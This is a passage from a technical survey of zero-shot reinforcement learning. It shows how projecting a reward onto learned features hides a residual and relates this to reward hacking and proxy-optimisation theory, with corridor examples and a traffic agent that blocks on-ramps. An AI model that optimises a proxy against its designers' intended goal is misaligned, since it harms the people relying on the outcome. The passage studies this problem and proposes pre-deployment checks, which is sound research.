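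The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology shows how different such rewards can be. Any continuous map from the surface of a ball in $d+1$ dimensions to lists of $d$ numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. Neural networks are continuous maps, so the theorem applies to a learned encoder that reads a fixed set of labelled states and outputs a code of $d$ numbers. If $d$ is smaller than the number of states minus one, some non-constant reward $r$ has the same code as its opposite, $-r$.

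With uniform data and the features 1, $x$ and $x^2$, a corridor agent gives the code $(0,0,0)$ to both of these rewards:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| $-r$ | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The best plan is to stay in cell 1 for the first reward and in cell 3 for the second. From cell 2 with $\gamma = 0.9$, either plan earns 20. But the agent has only one policy for both rewards, and whatever it earns on one it loses on the other, so it falls short by 20 or more on at least one of them. A nonlinear encoder with three outputs would still give some pair of opposite rewards the same encoding, though it would be a different pair.

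The theorem does not show that anyone would want to supply such a reward. Rewards can also share a code without harm if they have the same best policy. A learned encoder is therefore useful if it confuses only rewards that users never supply or that have the same best policy. Whether it does so depends on how closely its training rewards resemble the users' rewards.

### Predicting the distribution of feature values

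Reinke and Alameda-Pineda leave the features as they are and change what the agent predicts about them. Suppose one corridor policy stays in cell 2 and another walks back and forth between cells 1 and 3. In the long run both have an average cell number of 2, so successor features can hardly distinguish them. A reward for being in cell 2 does. Successor feature representations therefore record how much discounted time the policy spends at each feature value:

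$$\xi^\pi(s,a,\phi) = \sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,p(\phi_{t+k}=\phi \mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a,\,\pi), \qquad Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \int R(\phi)\,\xi^\pi(s,a,\phi)\,d\phi.$$

The reward can now be any function $R$ of the features. With the cell number as its only feature, this agent can exactly evaluate the original corridor reward of 0, 1, 2, 3 and −1. Staying in cell 3 puts a weight of 10 on the feature value 3, where the reward is 3, and earns 30, while staying in cell 4 earns −10.

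A richer prediction recovers rewards that are nonlinear in the chosen features, but the reward must still be a function of those features. If the only features are indoors and outdoors, no function $R$ can reward the kitchen and not the hall, because both are indoors.

If the features take discrete values, the method is equivalent to ordinary successor features with a separate feature for each combination of values. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with ten values each have ten billion combinations, so a network has to generalise across them.

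The agent also needs suitable policies, which Reinke and Alameda-Pineda obtain by combining policies from earlier tasks through generalised policy improvement. Their transfer bound (Theorem 2) has no term for the distance between the reward and a linear span, but it still includes the distance to the nearest of those earlier tasks. Their convergence proof determines $\xi$ only up to differences that have zero value under the training reward. They call these differences meaningless for reinforcement learning, which is true for that reward, but such differences could affect values once the reward changes.

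They tested the method on collecting objects in a four-room environment and on a racing task with continuous features. They report that it did better than ordinary successor features on both general and linear rewards. Ordinary successor features can already express linear rewards, so expressivity can't explain all of the advantage.

### Searching over successor measures

Proto successor measures, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2024, seem to avoid encoding the reward altogether. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that the method writes the successor-measure density of every policy as

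$$m^{\pi_y}(s,a,x) = \Phi(s,a,x)^\top y + b(s,a,x),$$

where $\Phi$ and $b$ are the same for all policies and the $d$ numbers in $y$ identify the policy. Once the reward arrives, the agent searches for the $y$ with the highest expected return, subject to the condition that no state has a negative number of visits.

The reward still enters only through learned functions. In practice, the method averages over recorded transitions, and its objective becomes

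$$\mathbb{E}\big[m^{\pi_y}\,r\big] = y^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,r] + \mathbb{E}[b\,r].$$

The last term does not depend on $y$, and the condition on visits does not involve the reward. The search therefore uses the reward only through $d$ numbers, its average products with the components of $\Phi$, so two rewards with the same averages lead to the same $y$. If the agent then chooses actions by their value under the resulting successor measure, it uses the reward again, through its average products with $\Phi$ and $b$ from the current state. These functions vary with the starting point, so together they can distinguish more rewards than the search can. A reward that is uncorrelated with all of them still has no effect.

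The method also replaces the strict condition on visits with a penalty, so the search may return visit numbers that no policy can produce. With continuous actions, the method learns base features for universal successor features instead of running this search, and the agent projects the reward as usual. This version applies to the walking and running benchmarks.

### Learning the residual

All the methods so far encode the reward before the agent acts. If the agent can observe true rewards in the environment, it can learn what the encoding left out. Touati and Ollivier suggested in their first FB paper that a learned correction could be added to FB's values. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into ReLA (residual latent adaptation). A policy's value is the sum of a part from the projected reward and a part from the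 residual. Pretraining supplies an estimate of the first part, $\psi^\top z_r$, where $z_r$ is the task vector from the usual regression. ReLA keeps this estimate fixed and trains a small second network, with two layers of 64 units, to estimate the residual part from the observed rewards. It then changes $z$ by gradient ascent on the corrected value and leaves the policy network fixed, so it searches over at most a few hundred numbers instead of the policy network's millions of weights.

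The fixed estimate describes the original policy $\pi_{z_r}$, but $z$ moves away from $z_r$. The second network therefore has to account for the residual, the change of policy, and pretraining errors.

For example, with the original data, the quadratic corridor agent walks to cell 4, the penalised cell. Staying there is worth 28.1 under the projected reward, compared with 26.5 for staying in cell 3. The residual adds −38.1 for cell 4 and 3.5 for cell 3, which brings the totals to −10 and 30. Once the second network has learned these corrections, cell 3 has the higher value, and the agent can move $z$ to a policy that stops there because its family already contains one.

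The same correction helps little when the only features are 1 and $x$. The agent learns that cell 4 is bad, but it still has no policy for stopping in cell 3, because ReLA removes the residual from the objective without adding policies to the family.

### Testing task vectors directly

ReLA's second network needs data before its predictions are any good, and early mistakes can make the policy worse. In the same paper, Sikchi and colleagues propose LoLA (lookahead latent adaptation), which learns no new value function. It keeps a normal distribution over task vectors, centred at first on $z_r$, and repeats these steps:

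1. Choose a starting state, either a usual one or a state that the agent has visited during adaptation.
2. Draw several task vectors and run the policy for each one from that state for $n$ steps.
3. Add up the true discounted rewards of each run. Estimate the return after step $n$ with the pretrained successor features and the projected reward.
4. Compare each run with the average of the others, and move the centre of the distribution towards the task vectors that did better.

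The projected reward affects only the estimate of the return after step $n$. In the experiments, $n$ was 100 or 250 and the discount factor was 0.98, so this estimate had a weight of 0.13 or 0.006. LoLA is therefore guided almost entirely by true rewards. But if a penalty usually comes more than $n$ steps later, the agent still judges it by the projection.

LoLA must also reset the environment to a state the agent has visited, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot.

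Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 64 tasks. For 19 of them, involving a point mass, cheetah, walker and four-legged robot, they adapted agents pretrained with FB, HILP and proto successor measures. For the other 45, which were humanoid tasks, they used the Meta Motivo model.

Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved on the zero-shot policy by about 10% on the first group and 40% on the humanoid. After 300 episodes, adjusting $z$ had improved performance by 10–30% on the first group and 40–50% on the humanoid. LoLA improved steadily throughout. ReLA first lost performance on the point-mass tasks but eventually did about as well as LoLA on the first group. It often reached quite different task vectors, so many values of $z$ can lead to similar returns.

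Fine-tuning the whole policy network was much worse over this period. Humanoid agents trained this way lost their pretrained skills within a few steps and did not recover quickly. Searching only a small family of policies limits what the agent can eventually learn, but prevents it from losing its pretrained skills.

Not all of these gains come from correcting the projection. ReLA's separate residual network helped on the first group of tasks but not on the humanoid, where starting from $z_r$ mattered most. Meta Motivo also trains its policies to move like a human, and Sikchi and colleagues suggest that this may prevent the usual inference from finding the best policy for a task. The results also depend on how often the agent encounters a reward. In Tu and colleagues' comparison on sparse tasks, agents performed worse on average after 20 episodes of either method than they did with the plain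 least-squares vector.

### Training on the true or the projected reward

Another experiment in the same paper comes closest to measuring how much dropping the residual hurts performance. Sikchi and colleagues kept the pretrained policies and used TD3 to search for $z$ from scratch for 3 million training steps. They ran the search with the supplied reward and with the projected one, using either stored data or new interaction. The results are averages over the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot tasks.

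- Searching with the projected reward on stored data already improved on the zero-shot policy, by about 10–15% for HILP and proto successor measures. If pretraining had worked perfectly, $\pi_{z_r}$ would have been the best policy for this reward already, so part of the usual loss comes from imperfect pretraining.
- Searching with the projected reward through new interaction could lower the true return. Sikchi and colleagues conjecture that the agent reached states unlike its training data, where the features predicted the reward badly.
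- Searching with the true reward gave better results in both settings, and interaction was better overall than stored data.

The policies and the search method were the same, so the difference between the two rewards can be attributed to the substitution. This difference probably underestimates the total loss, because the search was limited to the pretrained family. The experiment also does not show whether the features could not express the reward or the least-squares fit was poor. This matters because BLS recovered large losses on some tasks without any new rewards.

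### Choosing the training tasks

Di Ventura's survey of errors found that adding features shrinks the residual but makes the policies harder to learn. Better training tasks could ease this trade-off. Bendib and colleagues take random segments of recorded trajectories, sum the discounted features along each one and rescale the sum to length 1. Each result is a task vector that roughly rewards the behavior in its segment. They fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors and draw training tasks from it instead of from all directions equally.

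With the usual sampling, performance fell sharply beyond about 100 features and nearly collapsed on the cheetah and walker tasks at 750 and 1,000 features. Performance stayed fairly stable up to 1,000 features when tasks came from the data. This makes large feature sets usable, but it also means the extra features brought little benefit. The residual does not seem to be the main limit on these locomotion tasks, which agrees with the modest effect of auto-regressive features.

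Training tasks of this kind favour what the data already contain. A corridor agent with the features 1 and $x$, neither of which is ever negative, would extract only tasks with positive weights, so it would train on many versions of "go right" and almost never on "go left". Centring the features around zero would avoid this, but rarely recorded behaviours would still be rare among the tasks. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that no choice of training tasks can recover a reward outside the span of the features.

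Meta-reinforcement learning trains the process of adapting. The agent practises on many tasks and learns to use the rewards it observes, often through a network that takes its recent states, actions and rewards as input. It learns its own rule for adapting, whereas ReLA and LoLA apply a fixed rule for improving $z$. It can therefore learn to explore efficiently and to recognise a familiar kind of task from very few rewards. Sikchi and colleagues suggest such techniques for future work.

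The reward need not be linear, but the agent needs a suitable distribution of practice tasks. If a new task resembles none of them, the agent may interpret the first rewards as evidence for a familiar task and act accordingly. Functional reward encoding also depends on a suitable distribution of tasks, and Cetin and colleagues describe it as akin to meta-reinforcement learning without hand-designed tasks. But its encoder receives the labels before the agent acts, so later rewards cannot correct a mistake.

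### What true feedback costs

Di Ventura and colleagues treat zero-shot as a matter of degree when a method only searches among policies it already has, as proto successor measures do. They exclude fine-tuning because it uses additional data at test time. ReLA and LoLA select only pretrained policies, but they fall outside the zero-shot setting because they need new rewards and many updates to do so.

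Running 20 episodes may be acceptable for an ordinary task in a simulator. When the task involves a penalty, though, those episodes can cause the harm the penalty is meant to prevent. The quadratic corridor agent, for example, can learn from experience that cell 4 is bad only by going there. If the user has the reward as a formula and the old data are still available, the agent can avoid this by labelling the stored states and training on the true reward offline. That works only if the stored data include the dangerous states, and it requires further training for every new reward, which zero-shot methods were meant to make unnecessary.

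## Why the agent cannot see the gap, and whether it is reward misspecification

The corridor agent in cell 3 predicts a return of 37.1 for walking to the penalised cell but receives −10. Better pretraining would not correct this prediction, because the agent's value estimates have no term for the residual.

### Why the predicted value leaves out the residual

The explanation is a derivation made here from the FB formulas, not a theorem from a paper. FB predicts the value of any policy $\pi_{z'}$ on any reward $f$ as $F(s,a,z')^\top\mathbb{E}_\rho[Bf]$. Apply this to the supplied reward, $r = \hat r + e$:

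$$F^\top\mathbb{E}_\rho[B\,r] = F^\top\mathbb{E}_\rho[B\,\hat r] + F^\top\mathbb{E}_\rho[B\,e] = F^\top\mathbb{E}_\rho[B\,\hat r].$$

The term with $e$ vanishes because the residual's average product with every feature is zero. FB therefore predicts the same value for $r$ and $\hat r$. For the selected policy $\pi_z$, both predictions equal $F^\top z$, which Touati and Ollivier use as the Q-function. This holds for every policy in the family and every state and action, regardless of how large the residual is or how well $F$ is trained. The same is true of successor features, because regressing $\hat r$ onto the features gives the same $z$ as regressing $r$.

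Running the policy does not expose the error either. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent compares each reward it receives with the reward its value estimate implied, and adjusts the estimate. A zero-shot agent cannot do this because it receives no rewards after computing $z$. If pretraining succeeded, its values are also consistent from one step to the next, because they are the correct values for $\hat r$.

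Training several copies of $F$ on the same $B$ would not help detect the residual, since each copy would predict a value of zero for it. Agents with separately learned features would usually project the reward onto different spans, so disagreement between them could reveal part of the residual.

The residual is hidden only from the agent's own estimates. Anyone who has the reward labels can compute it.

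### Checks before deployment

An operator can start by computing the projected reward on the labelled states, which is $\phi(s)^\top z$ with successor features and $B(s)^\top\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]^{-1}z$ with FB, and comparing it with the supplied reward. The largest residuals matter more than the average, which is small in the corridor. This check covers only states in the sample. If the reward is a formula, the operator can also run the check on invented states, such as a robot at the edge of a staircase, although the learned features may be unreliable that far from the data.

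The operator can check whether the errors fall in important places by comparing how the two rewards rank states. The operator lists the states with the highest projected reward and looks up their supplied rewards, then lists the states with the lowest supplied reward and looks up their projected rewards. An overall rank statistic can miss these errors. In the corridor, the projected reward correctly orders 97% of state pairs drawn from the data, ignoring ties, yet it ranks the worst cell first.

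Even a correct ranking does not guarantee the right policy, because the best policy also depends on how large the rewards are and how long they take to reach.

Rollouts test the states the policy reaches. The operator runs $\pi_z$ in a simulator and adds up the discounted residual along the way, which gives the policy's return on $e$. FB's own occupancy estimates cannot replace the simulator because, as Asadulaev and colleagues show, they are linear in $B$ and so always give a return of zero on the residual.

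The operator can use the same rollouts to compare the return the agent predicted, the return it earned on $\hat r$, and the return it earned on $r$. A gap between the first two suggests imperfect pretraining, and a gap between the last two is the return on the residual. If the implementation rescales $z$, the operator has to undo the rescaling before comparing, or the predicted return will be in the wrong units.

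The table shows the checks for the original corridor, the clock face, and a new corridor with a treasure. In the new corridor, the rewards are 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and cell 0 has 1% of the data. Its agent again has the features 1 and $x$. All three agents are perfectly trained with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| | Penalty corridor, from cell 3 | Treasure corridor, from cell 4 | Clock face, from three o'clock |
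|---|---|---|---|
| Largest residual in any state | −4.71 | 9.43 | 0.83 |
| Supplied reward where $\hat r$ is highest | −1 (worst) | 4 (second best) | 1 (best) |
| Residual per step in the rollout | −4.71 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Predicted return | 37.1 | 38.1 | 1.7 |
| True return | −10 | 40 | 10 |
| Return lost | 40 | 38.5 | 0 |

The treasure agent stays in cell 4 and earns slightly more than it predicted, so its rollouts look excellent. It never visits cell 0, where it could have earned nearly twice as much. Only the check on labelled states reveals the problem, and only if the sample includes cell 0. The clock agent, by contrast, has an optimal policy even though its prediction is badly wrong.

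Even together, these checks don't show the best possible return. To find it, the operator would have to train an agent directly on the supplied reward, which may be worth doing for a few test tasks.

### How far the humanoid models fall short

Tu and colleagues scored Meta Motivo relative to an expert, which we take as a stand-in for an agent trained directly on each reward. The five published models scored 39% below the expert with their usual weighted average and 50% below it with ordinary least squares.

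Several errors contribute to these gaps. The best task vectors that Tu's group found reduced the shortfall to 30% with the same features and policies. At least two fifths of the loss under least squares therefore came from choosing the wrong policy from the family.

Sikchi and colleagues improved humanoid performance by 40–50% when they adjusted the task vector with true rewards. The same gain would raise a score of 0.61 to roughly 0.85 to 0.92, but the two papers may not have started from comparable scores. The improvement also does not measure the residual alone.

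Part of the gap may also come from Meta Motivo's humanlike style, since an expert without that restriction can use any movement that scores well.

Sikchi's group compared $r$ and $\hat r$ only by searching among pretrained policies. A cleaner experiment would train two new agents with the same algorithm and no style objective, one on $r$ and the other on $\hat r$, and compare their returns on $r$.

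### Hackable proxies

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, reward misspecification usually means that a designer wrote a reward that differs from what they wanted. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the designer's reward $r$ may be exactly right, but the agent replaces it with its projection $\hat r$. The formal definitions of reward hacking can still be applied to $r$ and $\hat r$, because they compare two reward functions regardless of who produced them.

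*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot cleans three equally valuable rooms. A proxy reward that counts only two of the rooms reverses no ranking, but one that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the true reward ranks it below.

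"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over all stationary policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same is true among policies that are close to optimal.

By this standard, nearly every imperfect projection is hackable, including the harmless one on the clock face. Suppose the agent starts at two o'clock. Staying there earns 1.44 on the projected reward and 0 on the supplied one, while circling the clock continually earns 0.15 and 1.39. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite order, but the agent chooses neither and goes to three o'clock.

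Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. The theorem also requires a set of policies that fills some volume in the space of all policies. A zero-shot agent that always takes the highest-value action in a finite environment has only finitely many policies, however many task vectors it accepts. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, every reward has at least one useful proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable.

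Ignoring the case of indifference, the corridor agent with two features can only walk right or left. With the reward 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, walking right scores higher under both the supplied and projected rewards, so the pair is not hackable over these two policies. With the original reward and a start in cell 3, walking right scores 37.1 and walking left 3.6 under the projected reward, but walking right scores −10 and walking left 2.9 under the supplied reward, so the pair is hackable.

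Skalse et al. conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This advice suits zero-shot agents well, since the operator still has the reward needed to validate the policy.

### A proxy chosen for its correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition of reward hacking that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

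In one traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But an agent that maximised average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely.

A least-squares projection nearly always meets the correlation requirement. Suppose that the span includes a constant and that a base policy visits states as often as they occur in the data. The residual then has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $\hat r$, so

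$$\mathrm{corr}(r,\hat r) = \sqrt{\text{share of variance explained}}.$$

If the span of the features includes a constant, no other weighted sum of the features has a higher correlation with $r$ than the projection does. Without a constant, the projection can be negatively correlated with $r$. For the corridor agent whose only feature is the cell number $x$, the reward $5 - x$ and its projection have a correlation of −1.

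In the original corridor the correlation is 0.90. If the agent's starting cell follows the data distribution and the base policy stays put, the base policy earns 14.75 on average and the agent that walks right earns −5.4. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. A proxy with the opposite slope would have a correlation of −0.90 but would lead to a higher return from cell 3.

On the clock face the correlation is only 0.43, yet the zero-shot agent earns 8.2, while the same kind of base policy averages 0.8. Correlation on the data is therefore as poor a guide to the result as variance explained. Benchmark agents that reach about 80% of an ordinary agent's score probably do much better than the policies that collected their data, so they would not count as reward hacking either, even though they lose return.

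### Penalties for leaving the data

Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 limits how far a policy's true reward can fall below the base policy's. The limit depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward and on $\chi^2$, the average over the data of $(d^\pi/\rho - 1)^2$, which grows when a policy spends time in states that are rare in the data. They propose subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy return during training.

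In the glucose-monitoring task, the proxy reward prioritised saving money on insulin. Optimising it without a penalty reduced the true reward from the base policy's −72.6 thousand to −599 thousand. With the best penalty, the policy reached −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of an agent trained on the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their resulting bound is especially close to the problem of projection. Let $D$ be the policy's gain over the base policy in projected reward per step, and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of $\hat r$ on the data. For a least-squares projection with a constant in the span, their Theorem 1 becomes

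$$\text{gain in true reward per step} \;\ge\; D - \|e\|_\rho\sqrt{\chi^2 - (D/\hat\sigma)^2}.$$

This bound is tighter than the earlier one, which used occupancies and the average residual, because it uses the fact that $e$ is uncorrelated with $\hat r$. For the corridor policy that walks right, $D$ is 2.03 and $\chi^2$ is 73.2. The bound on the loss is then 2.02 per step, which matches the actual loss to two decimals. The version from Laidlaw's group gives a bound of 2.12.

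An agent cannot apply this bound using its own occupancy estimates. With the features 1 and $x$ and a perfectly fitted $F$, FB's estimated ratios give $\chi^2 = 3.86$, which exactly equals $(D/\hat\sigma)^2$, so the penalty vanishes and the formula predicts a gain of 2.03. The estimate misses the part of $\chi^2$ that lies outside the span of the features, where the residual also lies. Laidlaw's group instead train a separate network to tell the two policies' states apart, which could detect the difference.

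The penalty would also have to be applied before the policy is fixed. In the corridor, Laidlaw's penalised objective gives −0.26 for walking right and 1.48 for staying put, so it would reject the harmful policy. But a zero-shot agent learns $\pi_z$ before the reward or the correlation is available. Meta Motivo's pressure towards human movement may restrain the policy in a similar way, although the strength of that pressure does not depend on how well a given reward fits the features.

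Liu and colleagues also offer a version for rewards that are linear in known features. Using it with the agent's own features would mean assuming that the residual is zero, so it would not protect against a nonzero residual.

### Whether the theorem on omitted attributes applies

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually becomes harmful. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot's objective depends on only some of them. For example, a recommender system might optimise advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from the attributes its objective omits.

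Their Theorem 2 covers any objective that leaves out at least one attribute. It mainly requires that large changes in any direction be impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute be able to fall far enough.

To test the analogy, we can treat a policy's return on $\hat r$ and its return on the residual $e$ as two attributes. The basic set-up fits, because the user values their sum and the agent maximises only the return on $\hat r$. The resource constraint does not fit, because in the model the robot can always gain more of what it optimises by giving up some of what it ignores, and an environment need not offer that exchange. With the reward 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, cell 4 has both the highest projected reward and the highest residual, so walking there maximises both attributes. Under the model's Theorem 1, the return on the residual would instead have fallen to its minimum.

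The possible loss is also limited. For a fixed bounded reward and $\gamma < 1$, the return on the residual cannot fall below $-\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the theorem concerns attributes that can become arbitrarily low. In the original corridor, the agent pushes the return on the residual to its minimum, −47.1, but that outcome depends on the particular reward and data.

The model fits better when $B$ receives only part of the state, as in Ms. Pac-Man. Even then, harm follows only if the agent can improve its position by accepting more danger from monsters.

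Most projected rewards depend on all the relevant variables in an oversimplified way, rather than omitting an attribute completely. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026), Neth criticises the earlier model for leaving out such oversimplified proxies.

In one of their models of such proxies, Cross and colleagues have a person assign values to a finite number of states, and a test limits how many of those values a proxy may get wrong. If the person rates no state as perfect and the values are not all equal, permitting a single error allows a catastrophic proxy, one whose optimisation leads to the worst state. In their railway example, two switches have four possible settings. The agent values three of them correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth,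 which causes a crash.

The corridor has the same structure, because the projected reward is highest in the cell with the lowest supplied reward. But Cross's group prove only that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, not that a training method will produce one. Least squares returns one function for each reward, and an operator can inspect that function.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that a person should update the robot's objective as the world changes. A zero-shot user can easily supply a new reward, but this does not help if the agent has no suitable policy, as in the corridor with two features.

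### The case for calling it approximation error

There is a good argument against calling the gap reward misspecification at all. The designer wrote the correct reward, and an approximate method optimised it imperfectly, as all practical reinforcement learning does. The operator can compute the residual on any available state before deployment. The agent also has no hidden objective, because it optimises a weighted sum of known functions, which is easier to inspect than the objective implicit in most learned policies.

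In these respects, projection differs from the usual cases of reward hacking, in which the true reward is unknown or hard to measure. An operator who knows $r$ can run checks that someone with only a learned estimate of human preferences cannot. The mechanism also doesn't require an agent with hidden aims.

But unlike ordinary training error, this error can get worse as training improves. An agent trained on $r$ should approach the best policy for $r$, whereas a zero-shot agent approaches the best policy for $\hat r$, so perfect training can make it reach the penalised cell more reliably. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the truth, and that sense fits a reward outside the span of the learned features.

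*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats estimation error and misspecification as separate causes of a gap between a developer's intent and a model's learned objective, and argues that either can make further optimisation harmful. On this view, the projected reward can be a dangerous proxy even when the designer made no mistake.

The agent is therefore best described as optimising a proxy that its own reward encoding created. Calling this reward misspecification without qualification would wrongly suggest that the designer should write a better reward. The fix may instead be different features, different data or another way of fitting the task vector.

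Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. both cite real-world harm from optimising proxies, including recommender systems whose hand-designed rewards made users' experience worse. Those cases do not involve projecting a correct reward onto learned features, so they are not evidence that the projection causes harm. The losses measured in zero-shot agents are lower scores on simulated tasks, which do not show whether the projection has caused harm in a deployed system.
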